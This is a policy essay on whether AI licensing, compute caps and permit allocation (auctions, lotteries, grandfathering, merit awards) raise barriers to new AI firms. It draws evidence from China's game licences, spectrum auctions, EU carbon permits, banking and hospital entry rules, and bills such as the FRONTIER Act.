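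In an earlier and clearer case, Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, another coding tool, had to its Claude models in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. When Cognition bought Windsurf instead, Anthropic restored the access. Anthropic had limited computing power at the time and preferred to use it for lasting customers, which is a normal business reason, and security does not seem to have been a factor.

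American antitrust law generally leaves companies free to choose their customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. So a supplier can cut off a tool built on its model when the tool changes owner, which makes the tool worth less to any buyer that competes with the supplier. Cursor was large enough to get an extension and a new contract, but a tool with a few thousand users would probably have received only a termination notice.

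### China's game licences

The Chinese video-game market is the closest parallel for the effect of a numerical deployment right over many years. A company that wants to sell a game in China needs a publication number for that title, called a *banhao*, from the National Press and Publication Administration. Since July 2016 the requirement has also covered mobile games. A studio can build any game it likes, but in practice it cannot charge players without the number.

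The regulator accepts applications only from companies with a publishing permit. Foreign-invested companies cannot hold one and most studios do not have one, so a studio without a permit pays a permit holder to apply on its behalf. Unlike import permit holders in Malaysia, the permit holder is an additional intermediary in a business that the studio still runs.

Approvals have stopped twice, from March to late December 2018 (while the government was reorganising the regulator) and from July 2021 to April 2022. During the first freeze, a government plan to reduce short-sightedness in children said the authorities would limit the total number of online games. That made the licence openly a quota, though officials gave no figure.

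| Year | Games approved |
|---|---|
| 2017 | more than 9,000 |
| 2018 | about 2,100 |
| 2019 | about 1,570 |
| 2020 | about 1,400 |
| 2021 | about 750 |
| 2022 | about 510 |
| 2023 | about 1,070 |
| 2024 | about 1,420 |

Approvals fell after 2017 partly because officials refused most card and mahjong games, which had made up a large share of the earlier total. The rest of the drop came from a much tighter limit, and approvals have not come close to their old level since.

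Once licence numbers became scarce, companies whose approved games had flopped sold or lent their numbers to studios whose games had none. The government forbids this, so there are no official prices, but during the first freeze the Chinese press reported prices of hundreds of thousands of yuan for a number that had once cost tens of thousands. The buyer risked losing its game if officials noticed that the licence had been issued for a different one.

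App stores then began enforcing the rule. In 2020 Apple started requiring numbers for paid games in its Chinese store, and on the last day of that year it removed 39,000 games. Only 74 of the top 1,500 paid games remained, according to the data firm Qimai. Small studios had long sold games there without a number, and Apple ended this without any new law.

The most quoted figure for the harm to small firms comes from the state-run Securities Daily, which reported that about 14,000 game-related companies closed in the second half of 2021, or roughly 2,300 a month. In 2020, when approvals were running normally, 18,000 closed, or 1,500 a month. The 2021 count includes advertisers and merchandise sellers as well as studios. Another possible cause of the increase is the limit of three hours of online games a week that the government imposed on children in August 2021. The freeze probably put many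 small studios out of business, though far fewer than 14,000.

Large companies suffered too. Tencent ran the Chinese mobile version of PUBG for more than a year without being able to charge its players, and in May 2019 replaced it with a similar game that had a licence. Neither Tencent nor its main rival NetEase had a game in the first batch of approvals after the second freeze. But both had older licensed games that kept earning money and faced fewer new competitors. A studio with 20 staff and one finished game has no such income. If its costs were 400,000 yuan a month, it would spend 3.6 million yuan during a nine-month freeze before making its first sale.

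Many small studios stayed in business by working around the domestic market. Some made free games funded only by advertising, which the app stores treated more leniently for a time. Others sold abroad or through the international version of Steam, an online game shop that Chinese players could reach. According to the industry's own association, foreign sales of Chinese-made games rose from about $9.6 billion in 2018 to $18 billion in 2021. Big publishers earned much of that and would have expanded abroad anyway, so the total is weak evidence of how many small studios did the same.

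## Do licences keep new AI firms out?

China's game licences kept small studios waiting because officials limited how many they issued. Most AI licensing schemes set no such limit, and a newcomer's chances under these schemes depend on how much it has to pay, how long it has to wait and who wrote the rules.

### How a licence without a cap can block entry

The most obvious barrier is the fixed cost of a licence. Suppose a licence requires a security team, outside tests and a yearly audit, which together cost $20 million a year whatever the applicant's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million.

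Waiting for approval can cost a firm more than complying with the rules. Suppose a new model would earn $400 million, spread evenly over the year before better models replace it. A three-month wait would cost the firm $100 million, five times the yearly compliance cost. A newcomer, like the small game studios, also has no older product to sell while it waits.

A newcomer may also meet every licence condition but be unable to prove it. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and large developers offer them steady work. If they have no free time, the newcomer has to wait, even though the government hasn't refused it a licence. Unpublished criteria, like those of the American review framework, add to the problem.

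Established firms may also help write the rules. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer, a researcher at that free-market think tank, who says that incumbents often write AI regulation. Lawmakers lack expertise, so they ask the companies they mean to regulate. This can favour incumbents even when everyone acts in good faith. A company that already employs 50 safety researchers will sincerely think that every developer should have such a team, and a rule requiring one costs it nothing. Where firms can buy and sell the rights, an incumbent might also buy them just to keep a newcomer out.

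### The case that licensing is a moat

Critics call AI licensing a "moat", meaning a barrier that protects established firms from competitors. The argument became prominent in 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable AI systems.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They said this would make AI less safe as well as less competitive, because if thousands of apps depend on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. They also thought licensing would be almost impossible to enforce. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon,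 a leading open model of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million. A government would therefore have to watch more and more data centres to catch unlicensed developers.

The claim that licences protect incumbents is in tension with the claim that nobody can enforce them, because an unenforceable licence gives incumbents little protection. Both can be true only if some start-ups obey the rule while other developers ignore it. That is plausible for cheap models, which a small team can train unnoticed, but much less plausible for a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

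Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) draws on its author's time as FCC chairman from 2013 to 2017, when he oversaw more than three million spectrum licences. He found licensing anti-competitive "because only the chosen could participate", and saw broadcasters persuade the government to weaken or drop their public duties while they kept their licences. However, spectrum licences are limited in number because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and he acknowledges that AI algorithms are not scarce in that way. His evidence therefore applies more to capped licences than to the uncapped kind Altman proposed, though uncapped licences could also lose their public duties over time.

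The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. R Street describes safety advocates as the sincere supporters of AI regulation and large developers as its beneficiaries, since compliance costs fall hardest on small rivals and firms that haven't yet entered.

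It also describes a competitive market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023. This competition explains why a leading developer might want protection, but it also shows that newcomers were entering the market while critics were warning about barriers to entry.

Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported a fear that open models would be the first casualty of a licensing regime. A licence probably needs one organisation to hold it and be responsible for the model, but many people may develop and modify an open model with no one in charge.

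### Thresholds and the cost of training

Defenders of regulation reply that it need not cover small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers as companies rather than regulate particular models or uses. A start-up would then stay outside the rules until it became large, whatever it built.

They also reply that a company able to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork. American bills and state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That many operations would take an H100 about 83 million hours at a third of its rated speed. At $2.80 an hour, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract, this would cost about $230 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. The table adds the invented $20 million compliance cost to this budget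 and to three other illustrative ones.

| Newcomer | Cost of entering without a licence | With a $20 million licence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up building on another firm's model | $2 million | $22 million | 11 times as much |
| Start-up training a small specialised model | $20 million | $40 million | Twice as much |
| Firm training one model at the threshold | $230 million | $250 million | 9% |
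| New frontier developer over several years | $3 billion | $3.02 billion | Under 1% |

The same licence would keep out almost any firm in the first row and few in the last. This supports both the critics' fear of broad licensing and the defenders' answer, so the effect on entry depends largely on where the threshold is set. Revenue is a poor guide to whether a licence would keep a firm out, because a new AI developer usually pays its early costs with money from investors.

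The reply about training costs works less well for delay. The $100 million lost to a three-month wait would add more than 40% to the cost of a threshold run. A developer with a bigger model to sell would also lose more for each month of waiting, so delay, unlike an audit, doesn't become cheap as models get bigger.

If renting chips became ten times cheaper, a training run at the threshold would cost $23 million, and a $20 million licence would nearly double the cost of entry. But better training methods help newcomers by letting them reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

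New AI firms would face some barriers even without licences. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* identifies data and computing power as points where a few firms can already restrict entry.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

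The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies, so a big company couldn't avoid the upper tiers by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
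| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly outside audit, register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill's registration rule comes closest to a licence. It would bar a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. But the statement mostly lists owners, offices and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete one. A company that fails to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

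The verifiers don't approve models either. A verifier that gave a company a bad report would send the report to the Commerce Department, and the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do. The bill doesn't require the company to hold back the model in the meantime. Only the Commerce Secretary could stop a release, after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the verifier idea, wants the government to have more power to act earlier.

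The bill is therefore quite different from drug regulation, in which a regulator approves each product after reviewing trials. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, give several reasons to doubt that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI.

The verifiers themselves would need a federal licence. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law, and specialists could compete to find better tests. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that too few organisations may qualify, and that the shortage of assessors would then restrict entry as effectively as a ban.

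As a partial safeguard, the bill would not require any company to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department has licensed one that can take on work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how many verifiers exist and what keeps others from entering the market.

A company with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending is hardly a newcomer. A shortage of ordinary auditors, who need no licence, would do more to keep new firms out. A company that crosses into the middle tier has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier-model safety, and the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, which rules out some of the few candidates.

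A start-up that spent $1 billion on AI over three years and took in $51 million would have averaged $333 million a year in spending and $17 million in revenue. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would exceed that revenue but equal only 6% of that spending. A start-up with the same spending and no revenue would stay in the bottom tier.

Firms in the bottom tier still face legal risks. The penalty for failing to publish a report can reach $1 million a day for a developer of any size. It is also unclear whether a start-up that modifies another company's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The definition counts the original training run together with later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A cautious lawyer might advise a ten-person firm adapting a downloaded model to comply, even if Congress never meant the rule to cover such a firm.

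*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a co-sponsor who says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That description is fair for the upper tiers today. Officials would have to review the thresholds every two years. They could raise them to keep the description accurate, but they would have no duty to do so and could not lower them.

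The emergency power could both harm and protect new firms. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, which courts could review only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary made it final. A start-up with one model could lose all its income during that time. But the emergency power would be the only way officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and they would have to give written reasons. That would be an improvement on June 2026, when the Commerce Department never explained why it had put export controls on Anthropic's models. Officials might still get around the bill by citing a different kind of risk.

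Large developers' views of the bill don't settle whether it would protect them from new competitors. According to Saxena, a Democratic congressman said both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and third-party audits, which is the coalition the bootlegger theory predicts. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the audit rules in an earlier draft drew objections from industry. Large companies could also support the bill just because it would replace several state laws with one federal law.

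### California, New York and Illinois

State laws in California, New York and Illinois already apply their heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that began in California and spread to the other two states.

New York originally defined a large developer by computing power, but switched to a revenue test to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large developers. The law also exempts academic research at the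 state's universities.

A large developer has to file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in New York. It must also pay a share of the regulator's costs, which California does not require, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The effect on entry depends on how New York divides those costs. If the regulator cost $10 million and five developers paid equally, each would owe $2 million, and a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay as much as Google. If the regulator charged in proportion to revenue, the newcomer would pay very little.

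Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires one.

The federal bill would override these laws and require audits of some much smaller companies. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would not need an audit under the Illinois law but would need one under the FRONTIER Act. A single national rule could therefore burden a well-funded start-up more than the three state laws it replaced. But a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent only $500 million on AI would be better off under the federal bill.

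California's law is also the only one of the three known to offer newcomers something in return. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law calls for a public computing cluster. If California builds a large one, it could lower the cost of entry by more than the reports raise it.

### Apps, banks and hospitals

These AI laws are too new to have measurable effects on entry, but economists have studied older rules.

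The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. It requires no licence, so it isolates the effect of compliance costs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper's model estimates that the law cut the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. Success is hard to predict, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have been very successful.

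The law affected the whole store, so the study has no group of similar, unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the same period, such as Google removing poor-quality apps, could explain part of the fall, but a drop that large is unlikely to be a coincidence. Many apps cost little to make, so even a modest legal bill can exceed what their developers expect to earn. These apps belong in the first row of the cost table, so the GDPR is more a warning about broad AI rules than about rules for frontier developers.

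Banking is closer to frontier AI, because a new bank needs both permission and a lot of capital. More than 100 new banks a year opened in the United States on average from 1990 to 2008, but only seven opened in the five years from 2009 to 2013. Many bankers blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) modelled how entry had responded to interest rates and economic conditions in the past. It concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made new banks unprofitable.

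By that estimate, regulation prevented at most about 25 new banks a year, out of a fall of nearly 100. That is still a large effect, but other causes would explain most of the fall. Later events also suggest that regulation was not the main cause. In 2016 the federal deposit insurer shortened its period of extra supervision for new banks from seven years to three, but no more than about 15 opened in any year up to 2024.

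Certificate-of-need laws control entry to hospital care more directly. In many American states, a company must convince officials that an area needs a new hospital or service before it can open one, and existing hospitals can usually object. *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found that states with these laws had 30% fewer hospitals per person, and that states applying them to outpatient surgery centres had 14% fewer of those centres. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the laws from the effect of other differences between the states.

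Until 1996, Pennsylvania had a certificate-of-need law, which required hospitals to get state approval before adding major services. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) examines heart bypass surgery there after the law ended. The number of hospitals performing it rose from about 40 to about 60, so the law had clearly kept hospitals out. Patients also shifted towards better surgeons. But the new surgical units were expensive, and the economists estimated that the costs and benefits roughly cancelled out, which suggests that excluding firms does not always do the public much harm.

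The American AI laws and bills include no test of whether the market needs another model and no hearing at which rivals can object. This difference matters because a need test protects incumbents even from a competitor that meets every safety standard.

### China's filing system for generative AI

The largest test in AI of an approval rule without a cap is in China. Since August 2023, companies have had to file any generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. Officials call this a filing, but in practice it is a standards licence because the company cannot launch until they accept it.

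Applicants must first test their own models. Under technical requirements published in 2024, they must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. They must show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Much of this testing concerns political censorship, so its costs don't translate directly to a safety test elsewhere.

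The regulator created a simpler process for companies that build on an approved model. A firm whose app sends requests to such a model can register with its provincial office and name the model instead of repeating the full assessment.

| Total by the end of | Services filed | Apps and features registered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |

The first group of approvals, in August 2023, included the start-ups Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was about four months old, as well as Baidu and ByteDance. Later lists include banks, carmakers and public institutions along with AI developers.

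Approval has not been scarce enough to give approved companies much extra profit. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% after DeepSeek, then less than a year old, lowered its own prices. Companies sheltered by a licence would not normally have had to make such a cut.

The system may still have kept some firms out. As in Singapore's data-centre calls, officials name only the successful applicants, so there is no record of firms that were refused or discouraged from applying. Foreign companies have fared worst, since no American model had appeared on the lists by the end of 2025. Under the lighter route, an app's legal status also depends on whether its supplier is approved, though app makers can choose from hundreds of approved services.

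### Separating the licence from the cost of capital

Several Chinese start-ups won approval but later stopped competing to build the largest models. In early 2025 the founder of 01.AI said that it would stop training them because of the expense, and Baichuan shifted its focus to medicine. Both had the permission they needed, so money and competition must have driven them out. These cases show that capital costs can exclude a licensed firm, but they don't show how many firms the licence requirement deterred earlier.

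American state laws provide little evidence on whether licences keep new firms out, because they cover any model that operates in the state. A developer in Texas has to obey New York's law to serve New Yorkers, so there is no unregulated group of frontier developers to compare with the regulated ones.

A sharp threshold makes the burden of compliance easier to detect. If the burden is real, some companies will stop just short of the threshold. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models trained with slightly under 10<sup>26</sup> operations or, if the FRONTIER Act passes, for developers that keep their three-year AI spending just below $1 billion. If they found no such cluster, complying with the rules would probably be costing firms less than limiting their growth to avoid them. A cluster would show that firms were avoiding the rules, though some might have done so at little cost.

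The evidence on delay would have to come from regulators, who would need to publish the date of every application, the decision, the size of the applicant and any withdrawal. In China, applications pass through provincial offices, so researchers could compare similar start-ups in provinces with fast and slow processing. If start-ups in the slow provinces raised less money or closed more often, the difference would measure the effect of waiting, provided those provinces weren't also worse places to start a company.

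Developers' own accounts would also help if they separated the cost of compliance from the cost of safety work they would have done anyway. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities may spend $20 million a year on safety, and a new law may add only $2 million to that. For a newcomer that had planned no such tests, the law could add the whole $20 million.

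## Should rights be auctioned, drawn by lot, kept by past users or awarded on merit?

A government that caps the number of licences or the total amount of compute must also choose who gets the rights. It can auction them, draw lots, give them free to firms in proportion to past use (grandfathering), or award them by comparing applications on merit (comparative selection).

### Three methods for the same licences

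The FCC's move from hearings to lotteries and then to auctions allows an unusually direct comparison of the three methods. In the early 1980s it planned two cellular telephone licences for each city, one reserved for the local telephone company and the other open to outsiders, at first through hearings on the merits. Applicants filed long engineering and business plans, and their lawyers attacked rival plans. Most serious applicants promised much the same service, so officials were choosing between small differences at great expense.

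The lotteries that followed drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in Massachusetts and soon sold it to the telephone company Southwestern Bell for about $41 million, so the lottery winners received the money and Southwestern Bell ran the network.

The FCC began auctioning spectrum licences in 1994. It reported in 1997 that granting a licence had taken about two years on average by hearing, more than a year by lottery and about eight months by auction. For AI, that difference in speed may matter as much as the money raised.

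The highest bidder in an auction may be the most optimistic firm rather than the most efficient. In 1996, in a US spectrum auction reserved for smaller firms, a new company called NextWave bid about $4.7 billion, to be paid mostly in instalments. It went bankrupt two years later. Litigation over its licences lasted until 2003, and nobody used them for most of that time.

| Method | Who gets the rent | Spending to win | Who ends up with the right | New firms |
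|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | The winner, minus what it promises the government | High, on applications, lawyers and lobbying | The firm officials prefer | Can win, but experience usually counts in an applicant's favour |
| Lottery | Lucky applicants | Up to the full value of the right, if entry is open | Often a large firm, after resale | Can win, but may earn more by selling |
| Grandfathering | Past users | Low on the day, but firms may inflate their use beforehand | Past users, until they sell | Get nothing unless the government keeps a reserve |
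| Auction | Mostly the government | Low, because bids are a transfer | The highest bidder | Can win if they can raise the money and no incumbent pays to block them |

In the earlier example of a $96 million rent, an auction could turn most of the $72 million that four firms would have spent on lobbying into public revenue, though firms would still lobby over the size of the cap and the rules of the sale. Merit awards suit cases where the government cares about something bidders would not pay for, such as which hospital most needs to repair its software. But merit awards leave entrants dependent on what officials value, and almost all of Singapore's data-centre capacity went to established operators.

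### Free carbon permits in Europe

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is the best-known case of grandfathering. It is a cap-and-trade scheme, meaning that the government fixes a total quantity, issues permits that add up to it and lets holders trade them. During the first three years, governments had to give away at least 95% of the permits. Companies mostly received them according to past emissions. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write the method as

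*A* = *γ* × *H*

where *H* is a company's past emissions, *A* is its allowance, and *γ* is a fraction below 1 that falls over time.

Electricity prices rose even though power companies received carbon permits free, which many people had expected to keep prices down. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a permit for a tonne sells for €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up a permit the owner could have sold, so the plant produces only if the price covers its fuel and that €20. When coal plants set the market price, buyers pay €20 more per megawatt-hour, and the owner keeps the money because the permit was free. Nuclear plants needed no permits and also gained from the higher price.

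Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands were adding 60% to 100% of the value of their free carbon permits to electricity prices. An auction would have raised prices by the same amount, but governments would have received the money. Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits. Many manufacturers still got free permits because governments feared they would move abroad.

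The same reasoning applies to compute. In the earlier example, if a government caps computing time at 60 million hours, the price rises to $3.60 an hour whether suppliers paid for their rights or got them free, so free rights would not make computing cheaper for start-ups.

Grandfathering hurts a newcomer because the incumbent gets free permits and can spend their value on new plants or on surviving a price war, while the newcomer has to raise the same money from investors. The newcomer is no less competitive on each sale, since both firms face the same €20 cost for emitting one more tonne. The EU reduced the newcomer's disadvantage by reserving permits for new plants, 5% of the total from 2013 to 2020.

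Basing rights on past use also rewards firms for inflating their use, much as the import licences Krueger described rewarded firms for having idle machines. Regulators can avoid this by measuring use in a year that has already passed, but this favours the firms that were big then.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), notes that EU governments issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but that covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%, which he credits to a tighter cap. Subsidies for wind and solar power and the recession after 2008 also cut emissions, so the cap doesn't account for the whole fall.

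### Paying to keep a rival out

Anyone with enough money can win an auction, but an incumbent may be willing to pay more than a newcomer for the same right, even if it would never use it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why in 1982, using the example of a monopolist that patents a substitute for its own product so that nobody else can sell it.

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million from its market, and the government auctions one new right that would let a rival in. If the rival enters, prices fall and each firm earns $40 million, so the rival will bid up to $40 million. The monopolist earns $60 million more if it keeps the rival out, so it will bid up to $60 million. It wins by paying slightly more than $40 million, which leaves it almost $60 million.

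The government has collected $40 million and every bidder followed the rules, but customers still face a monopoly. This happens because competition shrinks total profit. Two firms earning $40 million each make $80 million between them, while one firm alone makes $100 million. The monopolist is bidding to keep the $20 million difference, which would go to customers if the rival entered.

The monopolist would lose the auction if the rival could bring in enough new business. If the rival could earn $70 million by serving customers the monopolist ignores, it would outbid the monopolist's $60 million.

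It also fails when rivals can enter in many ways. If the government sold three rights, each enough to let a rival start, the monopolist might have to pay $40 million for each, and the $120 million total is more than the monopoly is worth. And if the rival could rent what it needs from a data centre abroad, buying up the domestic rights would achieve little.

An incumbent has less reason to block a newcomer when it shares the market with others. If five firms would each lose $15 million when a sixth enters, they would lose $75 million in total, but none would pay more than $15 million on its own to keep the sixth out. A newcomer that expects to earn $40 million can outbid each of them, unless they illegally agree to share the cost.

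Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when firms race to invent something and nobody knows who will succeed, a monopolist may try less hard than a challenger, because some of the profit from winning would replace profit it already earns.

The mobile spectrum auctions of 2000 show how much the number of licences matters. The Dutch government offered five licences in a market with five operators. Most potential newcomers partnered with an operator instead of bidding against one, and the last independent bidder dropped out early. All five operators got a licence, and the auction raised less than a third of what the government had forecast. Britain had four operators, offered five licences and barred the four from bidding on one of them. A newcomer won that licence and launched the network now called Three. The British auction raised £22.5 billion in total. The two auctions also differed in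 timing and design, but the Dutch one gave newcomers little reason to bid.

A buyer who wanted to keep start-ups from getting computing time would have to buy most of a very large, divisible supply. If a government licensed only three companies to train frontier models and then sold a fourth licence, those three would have much more reason to pay to keep a new competitor out, though each would prefer the other two to pay.

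### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade scheme for inference, the computing a trained model uses to answer requests. They leave training out because they think a cap on it would damage research. They hope the scheme will save energy and give small, efficient companies something to sell.

Companies above a certain size would get free allowances each year:

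*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's output, measured as the number of operations its chips perform, possibly averaged over two years. *B* is a benchmark for power use per operation. *C* is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for clean energy or lower for past violations or monopolistic behaviour. If a company's own power use per operation is *E*, its allowances let it perform *A*/*E* operations.

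A company that uses 20% less power per operation than the benchmark could therefore run 25% more operations, or sell the surplus. With an output of 1,000 units it would have 250 to sell, while an equally efficient company with an output of 10 would have 2.5. A company that started this year has no output to count, and one below the size threshold neither needs nor gets allowances. Most of the income that Bornstein and Bedi hope will keep start-ups in business would go to companies that are already large.

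The formula would also penalise the efficiency they praise in DeepSeek, which got good results with less computing. A company that learned to answer the same questions with half the operations would be credited with half the output, so its allowance would halve within a couple of years. The scheme would instead reward it for buying newer chips that use less power per operation, which start-ups often can't afford.

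Because allowances grow with output, the total isn't fixed. If every company doubled its computing, the regulator would have to halve the benchmark to keep the total the same.

Bornstein and Bedi support the proposal with a simple model. A company that uses *x* operations suffers a loss of *x*<sup>−*k*</sup> from its model's errors, which shrinks as *x* grows, and pays *a* for each operation. Its best choice is

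*x* = (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>

When allowances trade at price *b*, each operation costs *a* + *b*, because using an allowance means not selling it. The company then chooses (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>, which is always less than it would choose if each operation cost only *a*. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, its use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

The simulations are graphs of these formulas at different prices. They show that computing use always falls, and that a company comes out ahead only if its allowance is large enough. In the example with *k* = 1, the allowance must be at least 8.3 units, or 83% of what the company used before. A newcomer with no allowance is worse off than without the scheme.

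These graphs can't show that companies would gain overall, because Bornstein and Bedi choose the price of allowances instead of deriving it from supply and demand. If every company in the example received 8.3 units and used 7.1, they would all want to sell with no one to buy, so the price and the gain would fall. The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out the incentive to use more now so as to receive more later.

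The assistance factor might attract more lobbying than any other part of the proposal. Each company has its own factor, and raising it from 1 to 1.1 gives the company 10% more free allowances.

### Auctioned permits in Plan A

*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and that governments cap the production of AI chips and robots. According to Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the plan would sell the permits to the highest bidder, let holders trade them freely and pay out the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

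In the scenario, the United States is allowed 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100 chips in 2032. A robot permit costs around $200,000, so selling all 80 million would raise about $16 trillion. The dividend of $45,000 a person would cost about $15 trillion for 340 million people. The two amounts are close, but compute permits are also sold in the scenario, and the robot permits might not all be sold in a single year.

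The public would gain most, since an auction takes most of the rent from the companies and the dividend pays it out. Growiec and colleagues treat the arrangement as a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They point out that ownership of the chips and robots would stay concentrated. People's yearly payments would depend on governments keeping the permits scarce.

The scenario is fairly favourable to a new lab. Companies have to publish their AI research, so a newcomer could learn the leaders' methods without hiring their staff. It could also buy permits from anyone who has them, and an incumbent trying to block it would have to corner a market of billions of permits. But it would need money for permits on top of chips, and it would need the government's approval. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes chips going only to licensed customers, with auditors and inspectors monitoring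 them, so a firm without a licence could not use what it bought at auction.

The policy researcher Séb Krier complained that the plan creates "state-administered scarcity rents" and gives governments dangerous control over technology. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that it would greatly cut the leading labs' profits and put more companies at the frontier. It adds that American presidents can already block a company's models with export controls, which is true, as Anthropic found in June 2026. But the permits would make that power permanent, and a government that pays each citizen $45,000 would have a strong reason to care about the revenue from them.

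Krier also doubts that publishing research would help newcomers much. He cites Epoch AI's finding that, since about 2018, better methods have mattered less to progress relative to raw compute. If he is right, entry would depend mainly on the price of compute permits.

Another critique, *Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has almost no procedures that bind governments when they decide which uses of compute to allow. This matters for entry because a new lab needs to know what it may do with a permit before it borrows to buy one.

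### Permits that depend on risk

Christoph would cap only the compute for high-stakes training runs and make the number of permits a developer needs depend on its safety, using a multiplier set by independent evaluators. Suppose a run needs 100 permits at $1 million each. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $80 million, and one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $150 million. The second developer could justify spending up to $70 million on safety to get the lower multiplier.

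If the government auctioned the permits, it would collect the rent, which Christoph suggests spending on auditors, testing and shared infrastructure in poorer countries. He doesn't say how the first permits would be divided, which determines whether existing labs get a windfall.

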